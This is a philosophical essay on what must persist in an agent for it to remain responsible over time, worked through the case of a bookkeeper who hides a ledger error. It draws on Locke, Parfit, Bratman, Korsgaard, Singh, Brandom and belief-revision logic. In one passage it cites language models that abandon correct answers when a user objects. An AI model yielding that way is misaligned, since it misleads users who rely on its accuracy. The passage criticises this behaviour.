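# What must persist for an agent to remain responsible: commitments, revision and evaluative orientation

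## The question and the terms it needs

The central question about moral responsibility over time is what must persist in an agent after a promise or a wrong for the later agent still to owe the promise or answer for the wrong. People mostly take the answer for granted. They expect each other to keep last year's promises and apologize for last year's lies, even though their memories, habits and values have changed since. The question belongs to both ethics and the theory of personal identity, and philosophers have disagreed about it at least since John Locke in the late seventeenth century. It now also arises for companies, whose staff turn over, and for AI systems, which engineers can copy or retrain.

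Suppose Mara, a bookkeeper at a small furniture workshop, pays one invoice twice. The supplier goes bankrupt, and the workshop loses 12,000 euros. Mara alters the ledger to hide the mistake, because looking infallible matters more to her than being honest with people. For three months the owner suspects a colleague of theft. Then Mara confesses and promises to repay the whole loss within a year.

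By the time the year is almost over, Mara could have changed in one of three ways. In the case of the amnesiac Mara, an illness has erased her memory of the error, the cover-up and the promise, but her values are the same, including her wish to look infallible. The reformed Mara remembers everything. She saw what the suspicion did to her colleague, argued it over with friends, and came to think that honesty matters more than a spotless record. She can explain why she changed. The injured Mara also remembers everything, but a blow to the head changed what she cares about. So that a difference in values doesn't affect the comparison, suppose the injury happened to leave her with exactly the values that the reformed Mara reached by thinking.

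Is she still responsible? That is really four questions:

1. Can she act as an agent now, weighing reasons and carrying out plans?
2. Does she still owe what she promised?
3. Is she blameworthy for the past wrong?
4. Must she repair the harm?

The four questions can have different answers. Suppose the injury had been much worse and had left Mara with the mental capacities of a two-year-old. In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson hold that a person must be a moral agent at a given time to be blameworthy at that time, even for something done long before. On their view, Mara would not be blameworthy after the injury. But the owner might still have a claim to his 12,000 euros, since a guardian could pay him from her savings.

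Blame can also remain after a debt ends. If the owner releases Mara from her promise, she no longer owes him the money under it, but letting a colleague take the suspicion was just as wrong as before. Even if she repays every cent on time, the colleague's name is still damaged, so keeping the promise does not repair all the harm. A person can even owe repair without deserving blame. Khoury and Matheson find it plausible that someone can owe compensation simply for having benefited from a past wrong, and they give the beneficiaries of slavery as an example.

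Promises are further complicated because both parties can change. In *Later selves and moral principles*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1973) imagined a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates and intends to give the land to the peasants. Fearing that his ideals will fade, he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. In middle age he asks her to consent. Most people think that someone who receives a promise can waive it if his mind is clear, and his is. Yet his wife may feel that she gave her word to the young man, and that the cynic he has become is a "later self" with no power to release her. Parfit claimed only that this view is intelligible. If it is, what Mara owes could depend on how the workshop's owner has changed as well as on how she has, though her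 blameworthiness involves no such second party.

### One and the same person

All four questions seem to depend on whether the later woman is the same person. That phrase has two meanings, which Parfit (1984) distinguishes in *Reasons and Persons* using billiard balls. Two white balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls, and a white ball painted red is still the same ball even though it has changed. Numerical identity is being one and the same thing, while likeness, which philosophers also call qualitative identity, is being exactly alike. When the owner remarks that Mara "isn't the same person since the accident", he means that she is numerically the same woman but her character has changed.

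Locke tied numerical identity to responsibility. In *Of Identity and Diversity*, he called "person" "a forensic term", meaning one used in judgment to assign actions and their merit to someone. It applies only to intelligent agents who are capable of a law and of happiness and misery. He distinguished the person from the "man", the living human animal. The man lasts as long as one life continues in one organized body, even as the body's matter changes, just as an oak stays the same oak while it grows. The person reaches back only as far as consciousness does. If the soul of a prince, carrying the consciousness of the prince's past, entered the body of a cobbler, the result would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

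On Locke's account, the amnesiac Mara is not responsible for altering the ledger if her memory is beyond recovery, because she is the same human being who altered it but a different person. Punishing her would be like punishing a man for what his twin did because the two look alike. Locke knew that courts do punish a drunkard who remembers nothing of the night before, and he thought them justified, because the prosecution can prove the deed but the drunkard cannot prove that he has no memory of it. He thought it reasonable to believe that on the Day of Judgment, when everyone's thoughts will be known, nobody will have to answer for what he knows nothing of.

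Locke's account makes responsibility depend on memory. Parfit reports that the philosopher Peter Geach found this view "morally repugnant", and Parfit himself thought that mere forgetting seems too little to cancel what a wrongdoer deserves. Changes of character seemed more relevant to him, though he added that on most views one would need to know the nature and cause of the change. Neither matters on Locke's account. The reformed Mara and the injured Mara both remember the ledger, so by his test they are equally accountable, however they came by their new values.

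The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid found a more basic flaw. His 1785 example, reprinted in Pomona College's *Intransitivity and criteria of personal identity* (2010), follows one man through three stages of life. As a boy, he is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the officer is the same person as the boy, and the general is the same person as the officer. Identity is transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), so the general is the same person as the boy. But the general has no consciousness of the flogging, so by the same test he is not the same person as the boy. Because the test leads to this contradiction, it cannot be what identity consists in.

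Reid thought Locke had mistaken the evidence of personal identity for identity itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he held that memories let people know their own past but do not make them the same people over time. Similarly, a man may recognize his stolen horse by its looks, but its looks do not make it the same horse. On this view, the amnesiac Mara has lost some of her evidence about what she did, and the ledger can supply what is missing.

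### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit thought that a view like Locke's could survive Reid's objection with two repairs. The first was to count other psychological connections besides memory. There is a direct connection when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, a desire or any other psychological feature. The second repair was to distinguish two relations that these connections can form. Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct connections, and it comes in degrees, from a single connection to many thousands. Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

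Parfit counted connectedness as strong if there are at least half as many direct connections over a day as almost everyone in real life has from each day to the next. He thought that no plausible definition could be exact, and he left open whether somewhat fewer than half might also be enough.

An example with invented figures shows how the two relations differ. Suppose that 1,000 connections link each day of Mara's life to the next, as in nearly everyone's, so that 500 are enough for strong connectedness, and for simplicity treat fewer than 500 as too few. Suppose also that a tenth of the surviving connections are lost with each further day. Mara on the 1st of the month then has 1,000 connections to Mara on the 2nd, 900 to Mara on the 3rd, 531 to Mara on the 8th, and only 478 to Mara on the 9th. Between the 8th and the 9th there are 1,000. Strong connectedness therefore holds from the 1st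 to the 8th and from the 8th to the 9th, but not from the 1st to the 9th, so it is not transitive and cannot be what identity consists in.

Continuity, by contrast, is transitive. The chain from the 1st to the 8th and the link from the 8th to the 9th together form a chain from the 1st to the 9th, and chains of any length can be joined in this way. This also solves the problem of Reid's general, who is continuous with the boy through the officer.

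But continuity guarantees very little about what the later person is like. With the figures above, less than one of the original 1,000 connections remains after ten weeks, yet the chain is unbroken. Real minds do not decay at a fixed daily rate, and most people keep some traits for life, but the definition does not require them to keep any. Khoury and Matheson rely on this point when they argue that blame can fade within a single continuing life.

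Parfit's psychological criterion of personal identity requires continuity with the right kind of cause, and it requires that no different person also be continuous with the earlier one. He needed the second requirement for cases in which one person seems to divide into two. The narrow version of the criterion accepts only normal causes. On that version, a person's character can change radically and remain continuous if the person changed it deliberately, grew older, or responded to experience. Radical and unwanted changes caused by abnormal interference, such as tampering with the brain, break the continuity of character. The reformed Mara meets this requirement. The injured Mara seems to fail it in this one respect if the change in her is radical enough, though her memories and most of her beliefs continue as before. Parfit preferred the wider versions, which accept any reliable cause or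 any cause at all, and on those versions this difference between the two cases disappears.

There is also a physical criterion, on which a person lasts as long as enough of her brain does, provided that nobody else has enough of it too. All three Maras are Mara by that standard, and very probably by the wider psychological versions too, since a patch of lost memory or a shift in values leaves most day-to-day connections in place. The three women differ in what they remember, what they value and how they came to value it, but the main theories would mostly count them as the same person, which is awkward for anyone who hoped that identity would settle the matter.

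### Then and now

Part of the confusion is about when an agent is responsible. *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* (2012) calls an agent's responsibility for an act synchronic at the time of the act and diachronic at a later time. Whether Mara knew what she was doing when she altered the ledger, and whether she could have done otherwise, are synchronic matters, and nothing that happens to her afterwards can change them. All three later Maras share that history, so they can differ only in their diachronic responsibility.

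Identity might be necessary for continued blameworthiness, sufficient for it, or both. A necessary condition is one without which a thing cannot hold, and a sufficient condition is one that guarantees it. Khoury and Matheson illustrate both with twins. Barry robs a liquor store, kills the owner, and convinces the detectives that his brother Larry did it. Larry looks just like the man on the video but is innocent, which suggests that blame requires numerical identity with the wrongdoer, not just likeness. Barry remains guilty, which suggests that if someone was blameworthy at the time, being the same person is also sufficient to keep her blameworthy later. The claim needs that condition because people who have done nothing wrong also remain the same people over time. One can accept that identity is necessary and still deny that it is sufficient in this way, and much of the dispute about changed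 wrongdoers is only about sufficiency.

An agent is answerable for what she did or holds if others may demand her reasons for it, and accountable if they may blame her, sanction her or demand repair. The owner might want to know why Mara let a colleague take the suspicion but have no wish to punish her or take her money, or he might dock her pay without caring what she was thinking. If he asks for her reasons, the amnesiac Mara cannot report what went through her mind at the ledger, but she can say whether she would still put her reputation first. The reformed Mara can give her old reasons and explain why she dropped them. The injured Mara can also recall her old reasons, but she would truthfully have to say that she dropped them because of a blow to the head.

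Parfit's direct connections include intentions carried into action and lasting desires, and his normal causes include changes of character that people deliberately bring about. These suggest three parts of an agent's organization that might help it remain responsible over time: commitments, revision and evaluative orientation. Commitments include internal ones, which are the intentions, plans and policies that constrain an agent's later deliberation. They also include social ones, which are obligations to another party that can stand even when the agent no longer intends to meet them. Revision is changing a commitment or value for reasons, in a way the agent can answer for, whereas replacement is a change that doesn't come about through the agent's own reasons. Evaluative orientation is the fairly stable pattern of what an agent values, cares about and counts as a reason. The amnesiac Mara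 has kept hers, but the other two agents have not.

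## How commitments tie an agent to its past and future

When Mara promised to repay the 12,000 euros, she formed an intention to pay, which is an internal commitment, and gave the owner a claim on her, which is a social commitment. The intention lasts only as long as she keeps it in mind, but the claim belongs to the owner, so it does not end if she forgets it.

### What an intention does

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2017) describes human beings as planning agents. Nearly everything they do on purpose is part of a longer activity that they have already partly planned. On this view, an intention is a plan or part of one, and differs in kind from a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) credits him with stressing that an intention involves commitment and is not just the strongest desire of the moment.

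Suppose that in January Mara decides to repay 1,000 euros a month. The decision settles whether to pay, so she no longer asks herself that every payday. It also gives her a new problem, because she can cover only 600 euros a month from her salary, so she takes on weekend bookkeeping for a café to earn the other 400. Then a friend invites her on a trip in March that would use up most of that month's instalment. She would still enjoy the trip, but she doesn't seriously consider it because it doesn't fit the plan. As Millgram (2013) explains the theory in *Segmented Agency*, someone who has adopted a plan also needs a special reason to reopen it, and if she doesn't reopen it, others can expect her to go ahead.

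People need plans because they have limited time and information and can't reconsider everything at each step. In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman defends three norms for plans. They should be consistent, include the means to their ends, and be stable over time. He doesn't think the general usefulness of planning fully explains why these norms apply in each particular case. He also bases them on what it takes for a planning agent to govern herself, both at a moment and over time.

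A stable plan can still change in its details. Bratman gives the example of a law student who switches from criminal law to tort law but keeps the plan of earning a law degree. If new information gives the student conclusive reason to switch, sticking with criminal law would be stubborn. Mara could likewise give up the café job and sell her car instead, while keeping her plan to repay.

### One person acting together with herself

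Plans also refer to one another. Mara's payment in March can be described as the third of twelve instalments only because of what she did in January and February and what she means to do in April. For Bratman, such links are a form of psychological connectedness and continuity, in the spirit of Locke's account of personal identity. They exist because Mara made a decision, unlike a memory or a lingering taste.

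Bratman uses a case from Jean-Paul Sartre to show what the links add. A young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and he thinks no common scale can rank the two values. He decides to stay, but later changes his mind and decides to fight. Each choice rests on something he cares about, so he governs himself at both times. But Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less fully over time than if he had kept to his first decision, because he has broken the links that planned activity depends on.

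Bratman first considers an argument that the broken links matter because of what plans are for. The function of plans is to settle things, so governing oneself over time involves letting them do so. He admits that this argument is inconclusive, since a critic could say that plans only have to settle things while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favor them, and the young man never thought that.

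His second argument compares one person at different times to several people acting together. When two friends paint a house together, each intends that they do it partly by way of the other's intention. Each intends to adjust to the other so that their detailed plans fit. They rightly believe that neither intention would last without the other, and they expect to succeed if both last. All of this is common knowledge between them. Mara's year has a similar structure. In January she intends to pay in June by way of an intention she will still have then. In June she intends to pay in order to follow through on her January intention, and she fits her budget to the details she worked out in January. She knows all this at both times.

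The parallel is only partial, since what a person does in June cannot influence what they did in January. For that reason, Bratman rejects Edward McClennen's idea of a fair bargain between a person's earlier and later selves. By June, the January self is no longer around to respond if the June self breaks the bargain.

The comparison helps explain why people value following through on their plans, but it doesn't show that they owe this to anyone. If Sartre's young man wavers, his self-governance suffers, but he breaks faith with his mother only if he had made something more than a plan, such as a promise to her.

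### Policies that speak for the agent

A policy is an open-ended plan for handling a certain kind of case. Some policies concern the agent's own deliberation. The reformed Mara, for example, might decide never again to count her reputation as a reason for hiding a mistake. Bratman calls policies like this self-governing and uses them to explain the difference between attitudes a person merely has and those she stands behind.

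The next time Mara finds an error in the books, she may feel the old urge to cover it up. The urge is hers in the sense that nobody else has it, but it goes against her policy. Bratman wants to explain where she herself stands without imagining a little person in her head who takes sides. Millgram reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Psychological continuity makes someone the same person over time, and self-governing policies contribute a great deal to that continuity because they guide her other plans for years. They also have the function of accepting or rejecting her motives. So such a policy has the authority to speak for her, in the sense that she endorses what it endorses, provided that it guides her choices and doesn't conflict with another self-governing policy.

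Millgram complains that Bratman never properly argues that what holds a person together also speaks for her. A police force may hold a state together, but that doesn't entitle it to announce the state's position. Millgram also imagines someone who spends lazy summers working out how he would weigh requests for donations if he were rich. The policy lasts for years and conflicts with nothing, and he would probably follow it if the money came, but it is still a daydream. A defender of Bratman could answer that the daydream organizes very little else in the man's life, but would then have to explain how much a policy must organize before it speaks for him.

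The theory also fits poorly with the distinction's usual purpose, which is to decide who is responsible. People sometimes excuse a rude remark by blaming the drink. Millgram points out that because such excuses have social consequences, other people must be able to check them, and they can't inspect a private hierarchy of policies. Mara's policies might settle where she stands, but the owner has to rely on ledger entries and bank transfers.

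### One body and one life

Parfit argued that a person's existence consists only in a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events. In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, Korsgaard (1989) replies that even if he is right that no deeper fact makes someone the same person later, people still have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent over time.

She starts with what unifies an agent at a single moment. After surgeons cut the nerves that connect the two halves of a patient's brain, the halves can function separately in some experiments. If they disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to the limbs, the body would try to do two things at once, and neither half would succeed. They have to agree because they have only one body to act with. Deliberation is a second source of unity. A person who deliberates chooses between their desires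 for reasons, rather than waiting to see which one prevails, and so treats some way of choosing as their own.

Korsgaard admits that a lasting body isn't enough to extend this unity over time, since a series of agents could occupy it one after another. The unity extends over time because most of the things people care about doing take time. A career or a friendship makes sense only for someone who expects to carry it on. "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead," she writes, reversing the usual order of explanation. She also denies that there is a purely present self with its own reasons, which could ask why it should cooperate with later selves. Any choice extends at least a little way into the future. Mara can't decide to repay by instalments unless she identifies with the woman who will make the transfers in the autumn.

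Parfit compared persons to nations, but Korsgaard prefers to compare them to states, which citizens create by adopting ways to resolve conflicts, make decisions and plan together. She thinks the human body is the basic unit of agency only given present technology. Thomas Nagel imagines a society that replicates people in new matter every year. Korsgaard accepts that such a series of replicas could count as one person, since it could carry out projects and keep up relationships.

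The account so far requires Mara to act as a unity but doesn't specify what she should do. Korsgaard's later work addresses this through practical identity, which she defines as "a description under which you value yourself" (quoted in White, *Backsliding and Bad Faith*), such as parent, teacher or friend. These descriptions help people decide which impulses to act on. Because Mara values herself as a bookkeeper, a discrepancy in the accounts gives her a reason to investigate that a carpenter in the same workshop might not have. Most people have a jumble of such identities, and Korsgaard thinks each person has to unite them into a coherent whole.

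Taking on a new identity does not immediately remove the old one. White discusses Samantha, who resolves to stop apologizing when she isn't wrong but apologizes again as soon as tempers rise. If her identity depended only on how she now describes herself, the apology would hardly count as her action. White thinks it is her action, because the identity she is trying to leave behind still shapes how she sees tense situations.

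The argument from one life gives Mara a good reason to see the woman who promised and the woman who pays as the same agent. It gives the owner less support than he might want, because it starts from what Mara needs to lead a life, and she might lead a good one without paying the instalments.

### Renewing a decision

In his Harvard dissertation, *Making Up One's Self* (2002), Luca Ferrero denies that past decisions bind later conduct. He argues that a commitment doesn't cause the later action, change the situation in which the agent later chooses, or give her a reason to act as she decided. It guides her only if she renews it when the time comes. If Mara decided earlier to pay in June and does so, it is because she makes the decision again then.

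Ferrero thinks planning can survive this. If Mara can assume she will still be rational in June, she can predict that she will decide to pay and organize the rest of her year around that prediction. If she doubts herself, she can make payment more likely, perhaps by setting up a standing order that would be a nuisance to stop. Ferrero treats such arrangements as the start of one long activity, so the commitment is to the whole activity rather than to a separate future act. Mara also doesn't have to think everything through again each month, which would take too much time. In June she can endorse the assessment she made in January and act on it, which Ferrero calls the division of deliberative labor.

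The two theories would predict about the same transfers from Mara's account, but they differ over what happens if she changes her mind without learning anything new. Bratman would say that she governs herself less well over time, whereas Ferrero would say that her January decision never had any force of its own. Millgram objects to a later version of Ferrero's view, from 2010, because Ferrero tries to give the momentary self a reason to listen to the earlier one. Millgram follows Nagel in thinking that anyone who needs such a reason is only a community of time slices.

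Ferrero may be right about decisions that concern nobody else. But a promise involves a second party, and the owner's claim doesn't depend on Mara renewing it.

### Goals and debts

Researchers in artificial intelligence have precisely defined both kinds of commitment. In 1990, Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque defined the internal kind as a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it believes that something is not yet true, wants it to be true later, and will keep wanting this until the agent believes it has become true or never will.

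Suppose Mara's goal is for the owner to get all his money back. The conditions for dropping it concern her beliefs, which can be wrong. If her banking app shows the last transfer as complete when the money never left her account, she drops the goal, as the definition allows, though the owner is still missing 1,000 euros. The amnesiac Mara loses the goal because of her illness, without believing either that she has repaid him or that she never will.

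A debt therefore needs a different kind of definition. The computer scientist Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, distinguishes an agent's psychological commitment to a belief or course of action from a social commitment, which a debtor has toward a creditor. A social commitment has a content (what the debtor must bring about) and a condition on which it depends. It also arises within an organization or system that supports it. For example, eBay penalizes a seller who fails to ship the goods.

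Mara's promise is unconditional, so in Singh's terms its condition is true from the start. If she had promised to pay only if the bankrupt supplier's estate returned nothing, the owner's claim would have become active only when that happened. A debtor violates a commitment by failing to do what it requires once its condition is true.

Six operations change a commitment's status or its parties:

| Operation | Who or what brings it about | Mara's case |
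|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor | Mara promises to repay 12,000 euros within a year |
| Discharge | The content becoming true | The owner has the full amount |
| Cancel | The debtor | Mara announces that she will not pay |
| Release | The creditor | The owner tells her to forget the money |
| Delegate | The debtor | Mara's brother takes over what remains |
| Assign | The creditor | The owner sells the workshop and transfers his claim to the buyer |

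Singh counts participants in a business procedure as compliant only if they fulfil every active commitment. For this purpose he treats canceled commitments like violated ones, so a debtor can't comply by canceling.

He also holds that a social commitment can exist without any belief or intention in either agent. The amnesiac Mara therefore still owes the money, though she may need a letter from the owner to learn this. Delegation separates the debt even further from her mind. If her brother takes it over after seven instalments, he owes 5,000 euros because of her mistake and her promise, and no memory or intention connects him to the woman who altered the ledger. The owner would probably want a say in who pays him, but once everyone has agreed, the brother owes the money just as she did. Mara, not her brother, remains blameworthy for the cover-up.

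These definitions specify who owes what to whom, but they don't explain why promises bind people. Singh appeals to convention, so that a price quote commits a merchant to sell because merchants and customers accept that it does. Whether an AI agent's promise could bind it in the same way would depend partly on what in the system could hold the commitment. Singh also recognizes a speaker's commitments to the claims they vouch for. These are close to the commitments that the philosopher Robert Brandom thinks people must integrate with their other commitments.

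### The Russian's new ideals

Parfit's young Russian, who later loses his socialist ideals, is a harder case than Mara's amnesia. The document in which he gave away his land works rather like the ropes that held Ulysses to the mast. Bratman regards the ropes as successful self-management but not self-governance, because they prevent Ulysses from governing himself at the time. The Russian's wife promised him that she would never let him take the land back, so the obligation is hers and is owed to him.

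Whether the middle-aged husband can release his wife from her promise depends on whom she now owes it to. Parfit thought one could intelligibly claim that she owes it only to the young idealist, in which case nobody can release her any more. But that view would have odd results for ordinary debts. Suppose a neighbor borrowed money from the young man and hasn't paid it back. If the middle-aged cynic has no standing to release his wife, it is hard to see how he has standing to collect from the neighbor.

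In Parfit's story the wife makes the promise, so the story doesn't directly test whether a promise binds someone whose own ideals have changed. To test that, suppose the young man promised the land to the peasants themselves, and they turned down other farms because of it. In middle age he thinks the promise was foolish. His plan has ended, and on Ferrero's view nothing in his old decision obliges him to renew it. But he can't release himself from the promise, because only the peasants can release him. He might ask them to, and he might even have good grounds, for instance if he had come to believe that the gift would ruin them. By asking, though, he would concede that he still owes them the land.

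A defender of later selves could reply that the cynic never promised anything, so he doesn't need to be released. This is consistent, but the peasants would lose their claim through a change in his politics that they could not prevent, while he kept the estates. They wanted a promise in large part to protect themselves against such changes. It seems more plausible that the promise still binds him and that his new ideals affect only how he feels about keeping it.

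### Doubts about the lasting agent

Treating Mara as one agent for a whole year is controversial. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends time-slice rationality, the view that what it is rational for her to believe or do now depends only on her present state of mind. Her January decision matters only through what she now believes or remembers about it. If Hedden is right, Sartre's young man isn't irrational just because he changed his mind. Bratman could accept this and still hold that governing oneself over time is an achievement beyond being rational at each moment. Korsgaard would deny that a self could have purely present reasons. Hedden's view is less of a problem for debts. If the amnesiac Mara has no evidence of her promise, it may be rational for her to spend the money on a trip, but she still owes the instalment.

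In *Time-Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility*, Sebo separates the person, who lasts for years, from the moral agent, which he supposes for the sake of argument lasts only a few seconds. The present agent is then never directly to blame for what earlier ones did. Sebo argues that most of what people want from responsibility would survive, because agents can answer for each other in several ways. He compares a person's successive selves to American presidential administrations. Each has a short term and can achieve little unless it continues what earlier ones began, and it becomes complicit in the policies it continues. An agent can also be open to criticism for sharing the character that led to a wrong, or be liable for something it would never have done. For example, a president may have to apologize for a war she would have opposed, because she committed herself to answering for her predecessors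 when she accepted the office.

Sebo tries this out on three husbands who each have an affair:

- The first half-consciously arranges his whole life around the chance of an affair, lies about it and would do it again. All his selves share the intention, so he is fully responsible even when he is at home with his family.
- The second is open to an affair only when he is at the bar. He feels terrible afterwards but hides it. His ordinary self is to blame for the lie and indirectly responsible for the affair, but not complicit in it.
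- The third discovers this side of himself on a trip to Las Vegas, unlike anything he normally does. He confesses and makes sure it can't happen again. His ordinary self could not have foreseen the affair and is not complicit in it, but he is still open to some criticism and must take responsibility for it.

Sebo's account relies heavily on commitments. He bases complicity on Bratman's theory of shared intention, and he thinks a person's selves have to commit to answering for one another if they want worthwhile projects and relationships. But a self that lasts a few seconds did not make the promise in January, and one that breaks sharply with the past may refuse to take it on. Sebo can still argue that such a self should pay, because it may have benefited from what earlier selves did, and because other people can't punish the guilty selves without also harming the rest. Those grounds might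 get the owner his money, but they make Mara's debt look like a by-product of sharing a bank account with the woman who promised, whereas people who make promises normally think that they themselves will have to keep them.

Millgram questions whether agents need to be unified. He thinks humans get by through specializing deeply in one way of life after another. Policies work well within a stable career or social role, but people can't have policies for situations nobody foresaw. He imagines a German-Jewish philosophy professor in the 1930s whose policies are to trust his old supervisor's advice, not to base decisions on outlandish rumors, and to keep politics out of his career. Following them would probably get him killed. If he flees, he abandons the policies that were supposed to define where he stands, and he has no further policy that calls for fleeing. Yet his escape is as much his own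 act as anything he has done. Millgram concludes that people have roughly one set of governing policies for each segment of life, with no plan or policy joining the segments. When they move on, they may be right to discard their goals and even most of their memories, much as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and is still the same animal.

The professor's case shows that a person can act for himself without a self-governing policy behind the act. Millgram acknowledges that Bratman offered only one model of self-government and left room for others. The case doesn't defeat Korsgaard's argument from the body either, since the professor has just one body to get across the border and must decide what to do with it. Her appeal to practical identity is more open to objection, because he may have to act before he has any new description under which to value himself.

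Starting a new segment does not cancel a debt either. If the professor borrowed money from a colleague before fleeing, he still owes it in his new country, however little is left of his former life. His escape raises a different problem. He seems to have excellent reasons for giving up his old standards, but he used those standards to judge which reasons to take seriously.

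## When a change of mind counts as revision and when as replacement

The professor who fled Germany could not have kept all his policies and survived. If remaining the same responsible agent required a fixed set of commitments, he would have had to obey them or stop being the person who adopted them. A fixed set would also be a poor basis for answerability, because to hold something for reasons, a person has to be able to give it up when the reasons turn out to be bad. Suppose nothing anyone told Mara could make her drop her wish to look infallible. Her colleague could still ask why it mattered so much, but no answer she gave could affect whether she went on wanting it.

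But people also lose commitments without changing their minds. The reformed Mara and the injured Mara ended up with the same values, but only the reformed Mara reached them by thinking, which raises the question of what the thinking added.

### Keeping commitments in order

Brandom's answer begins with three responsibilities that he draws from Kant in *PreHegelian Stages in the History of Normativity*. A person who judges something has to acknowledge what follows from it, have reasons for it, and give up whatever is incompatible with it. Brandom calls these the ampliative, justificatory and critical responsibilities, and he thinks a self is what has them.

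When Mara altered the ledger, she claimed in effect that the workshop had paid the invoice once. Since 12,000 euros were missing, the money must then have gone some other way. Her claim made theft a likely explanation, and she was responsible for that consequence even though she never called her colleague a thief. She also owed the owner a justification for the entry and had none. She knew about the second payment, which contradicted the entry, so she should have withdrawn it.

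These responsibilities also separate one self from another. Graves (2020) explains in *Responsibility and the Unity of Self* that nobody is responsible for the consequences of someone else's claims. If Mara claims that the workshop paid once and her colleague claims that it paid twice, they disagree, but neither has contradicted herself. If Mara makes both claims, she has to give one up.

She also doesn't get to decide what her claims commit her to. In one of Brandom's examples, a speaker who calls a coin copper is committed to its melting at 1084 °C, even if she has never thought about melting points. The metallurgists her community trusts with the concept will hold her to that.

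On this account, a self could in principle exchange all its commitments and still be the same self, as long as it remained responsible for making each exchange fit with the rest. This is promising if the self is meant to carry responsibility through change.

### The crook and the chameleon

Graves doubts that the task of integration is enough to bind anyone. He thinks a norm needs an "ought" that obliges people without forcing them, a standard to judge them by, and the possibility that they will fall short. The task supplies a standard, consistency, but its "ought" is weak. A clever crook can meet the standard by pursuing his ends with perfect consistency. A "moral chameleon", as Graves calls someone who adopts an end and abandons it as soon as it requires something unwelcome, can meet it too. If Mara's promise conflicts with a trip in March, she can remove the conflict by dropping the promise.

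A defender of Brandom might reply that the chameleon never becomes a unified self. Graves points out that the theory would then merely require corrupt politicians to be ruthlessly consistent.

Graves thinks Brandom can do better for factual claims, because a speaker's commitments can go beyond what she acknowledges. Suppose a detective believes that Colonel Mustard is in the billiard room but doesn't know that Mustard is the murderer. An accomplice who knows the truth can record both what the detective would say and what his belief commits him to, which is that the murderer is in the billiard room. Keeping both records gives people a practical grasp of the difference between being right and seeming right. But moral norms may have little to do with how things are, so Graves looks elsewhere for what holds a person to her ends.

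Graves draws on Korsgaard's argument that willing an end at all requires acting on principles. Someone merely moved by one impulse after another would be a heap of impulses, with no self to do the willing. The principles come from practical identities such as teacher or artist. Graves adds that other people help determine these identities, just as a strong chess player needs recognition from players whose judgment she recognizes.

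This works better against the chameleon than against the crook, who may have firm principles and the respect of other crooks. Korsgaard holds that a principle must be willed as a universal law, but a man could apply a rule to all his own choices and still refuse to let others follow it. The crook is less of a problem for an account of revision, because he can change his plans for reasons and answer for being a crook. The chameleon is more troubling, since his commitments are consistent after every change, yet he hardly seems to have reconsidered anything. If revision is to be more than making commitments consistent, the reasons for dropping a commitment have to bear on whether it was worth holding. Sometimes the fact that it has become burdensome is such a reason, but Mara can't treat the burden of keeping a promise as grounds for deciding that she never owed anything.

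### Being shown wrong

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, breaks answerability for beliefs down into six capacities. An ordinary week in Mara's job uses all of them:

1. Guiding oneself by the norms of a practice. Mara follows the rules of bookkeeping.
2. Forming commitments about what is so. She looks at the bank's website and concludes that the workshop has paid its timber merchant.
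3. Preserving those commitments over time. On Friday she relies on that conclusion when she plans the next payments.
4. Registering conflicts among commitments, and between commitments and new evidence. The merchant sends a reminder, and she notices that something must be wrong.
5. Revising commitments that turn out to be mistaken, and being motivated to do so. She finds that the bank returned the transfer, and withdraws her claim.
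6. Giving others an account of all this when they ask. She tells the owner why she changed the entry.

Rousse contrasts this kind of correction, which he calls normative revision, with causal updating, in which a system merely changes its state when it gets new input. He draws the contrast for language models that back down from a correct answer when a user objects, but it applies to people too. Suppose two bookkeepers each change a figure from 900 to 950 euros after a supplier calls. One checks the delivery note and sees that she left out an item. The other would have entered any number the caller gave him. Their new entries are identical, and the difference shows only when a caller is wrong, because the first bookkeeper would then ask for proof or refuse to change the figure.

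On Rousse's account, most action flows from habit, and it is enough that people can step back and examine their beliefs when something goes wrong or someone objects. He extends the idea to desires. A desire to learn the drums depends on thinking that drumming is worthwhile, whereas hunger doesn't depend on thinking it is good to be hungry. Mara's wish to look infallible was more like the desire to drum, so she could revise it by asking whether a spotless reputation was worth the harm to her colleague.

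He considers such capacities necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, because taking full part in holding one another accountable also requires recognition from others within shared institutions. The contrast also has a gap. It depends on the difference between revising a belief because it is mistaken and revising it because of pressure, but Rousse says more about how that difference shows than about what it consists in.

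### A formal model of changing one's mind

Logicians have described the outcome of rational belief change in detail. The dominant theory of belief change is the AGM model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied how legal codes change.

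The model represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, that already contains everything that follows logically from it. No real person believes all the consequences of her beliefs. But the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted K as the set of sentences she is committed to believing, which brings it close to Brandom's picture. Three operations change the set:

- Expansion, K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. If Cn(A) stands for all the logical consequences of a set A, then K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
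- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and gives up other beliefs only where it has to.
- Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

The Levi identity defines revision through the other two operations:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

In words, first give up the belief that p is false, and then add p.

Before Mara confessed, the owner of the workshop had three beliefs about the invoice:

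- L: The ledger is accurate.
- L → O: If the ledger is accurate, the workshop paid the invoice only once.
- O: The workshop paid the invoice only once.

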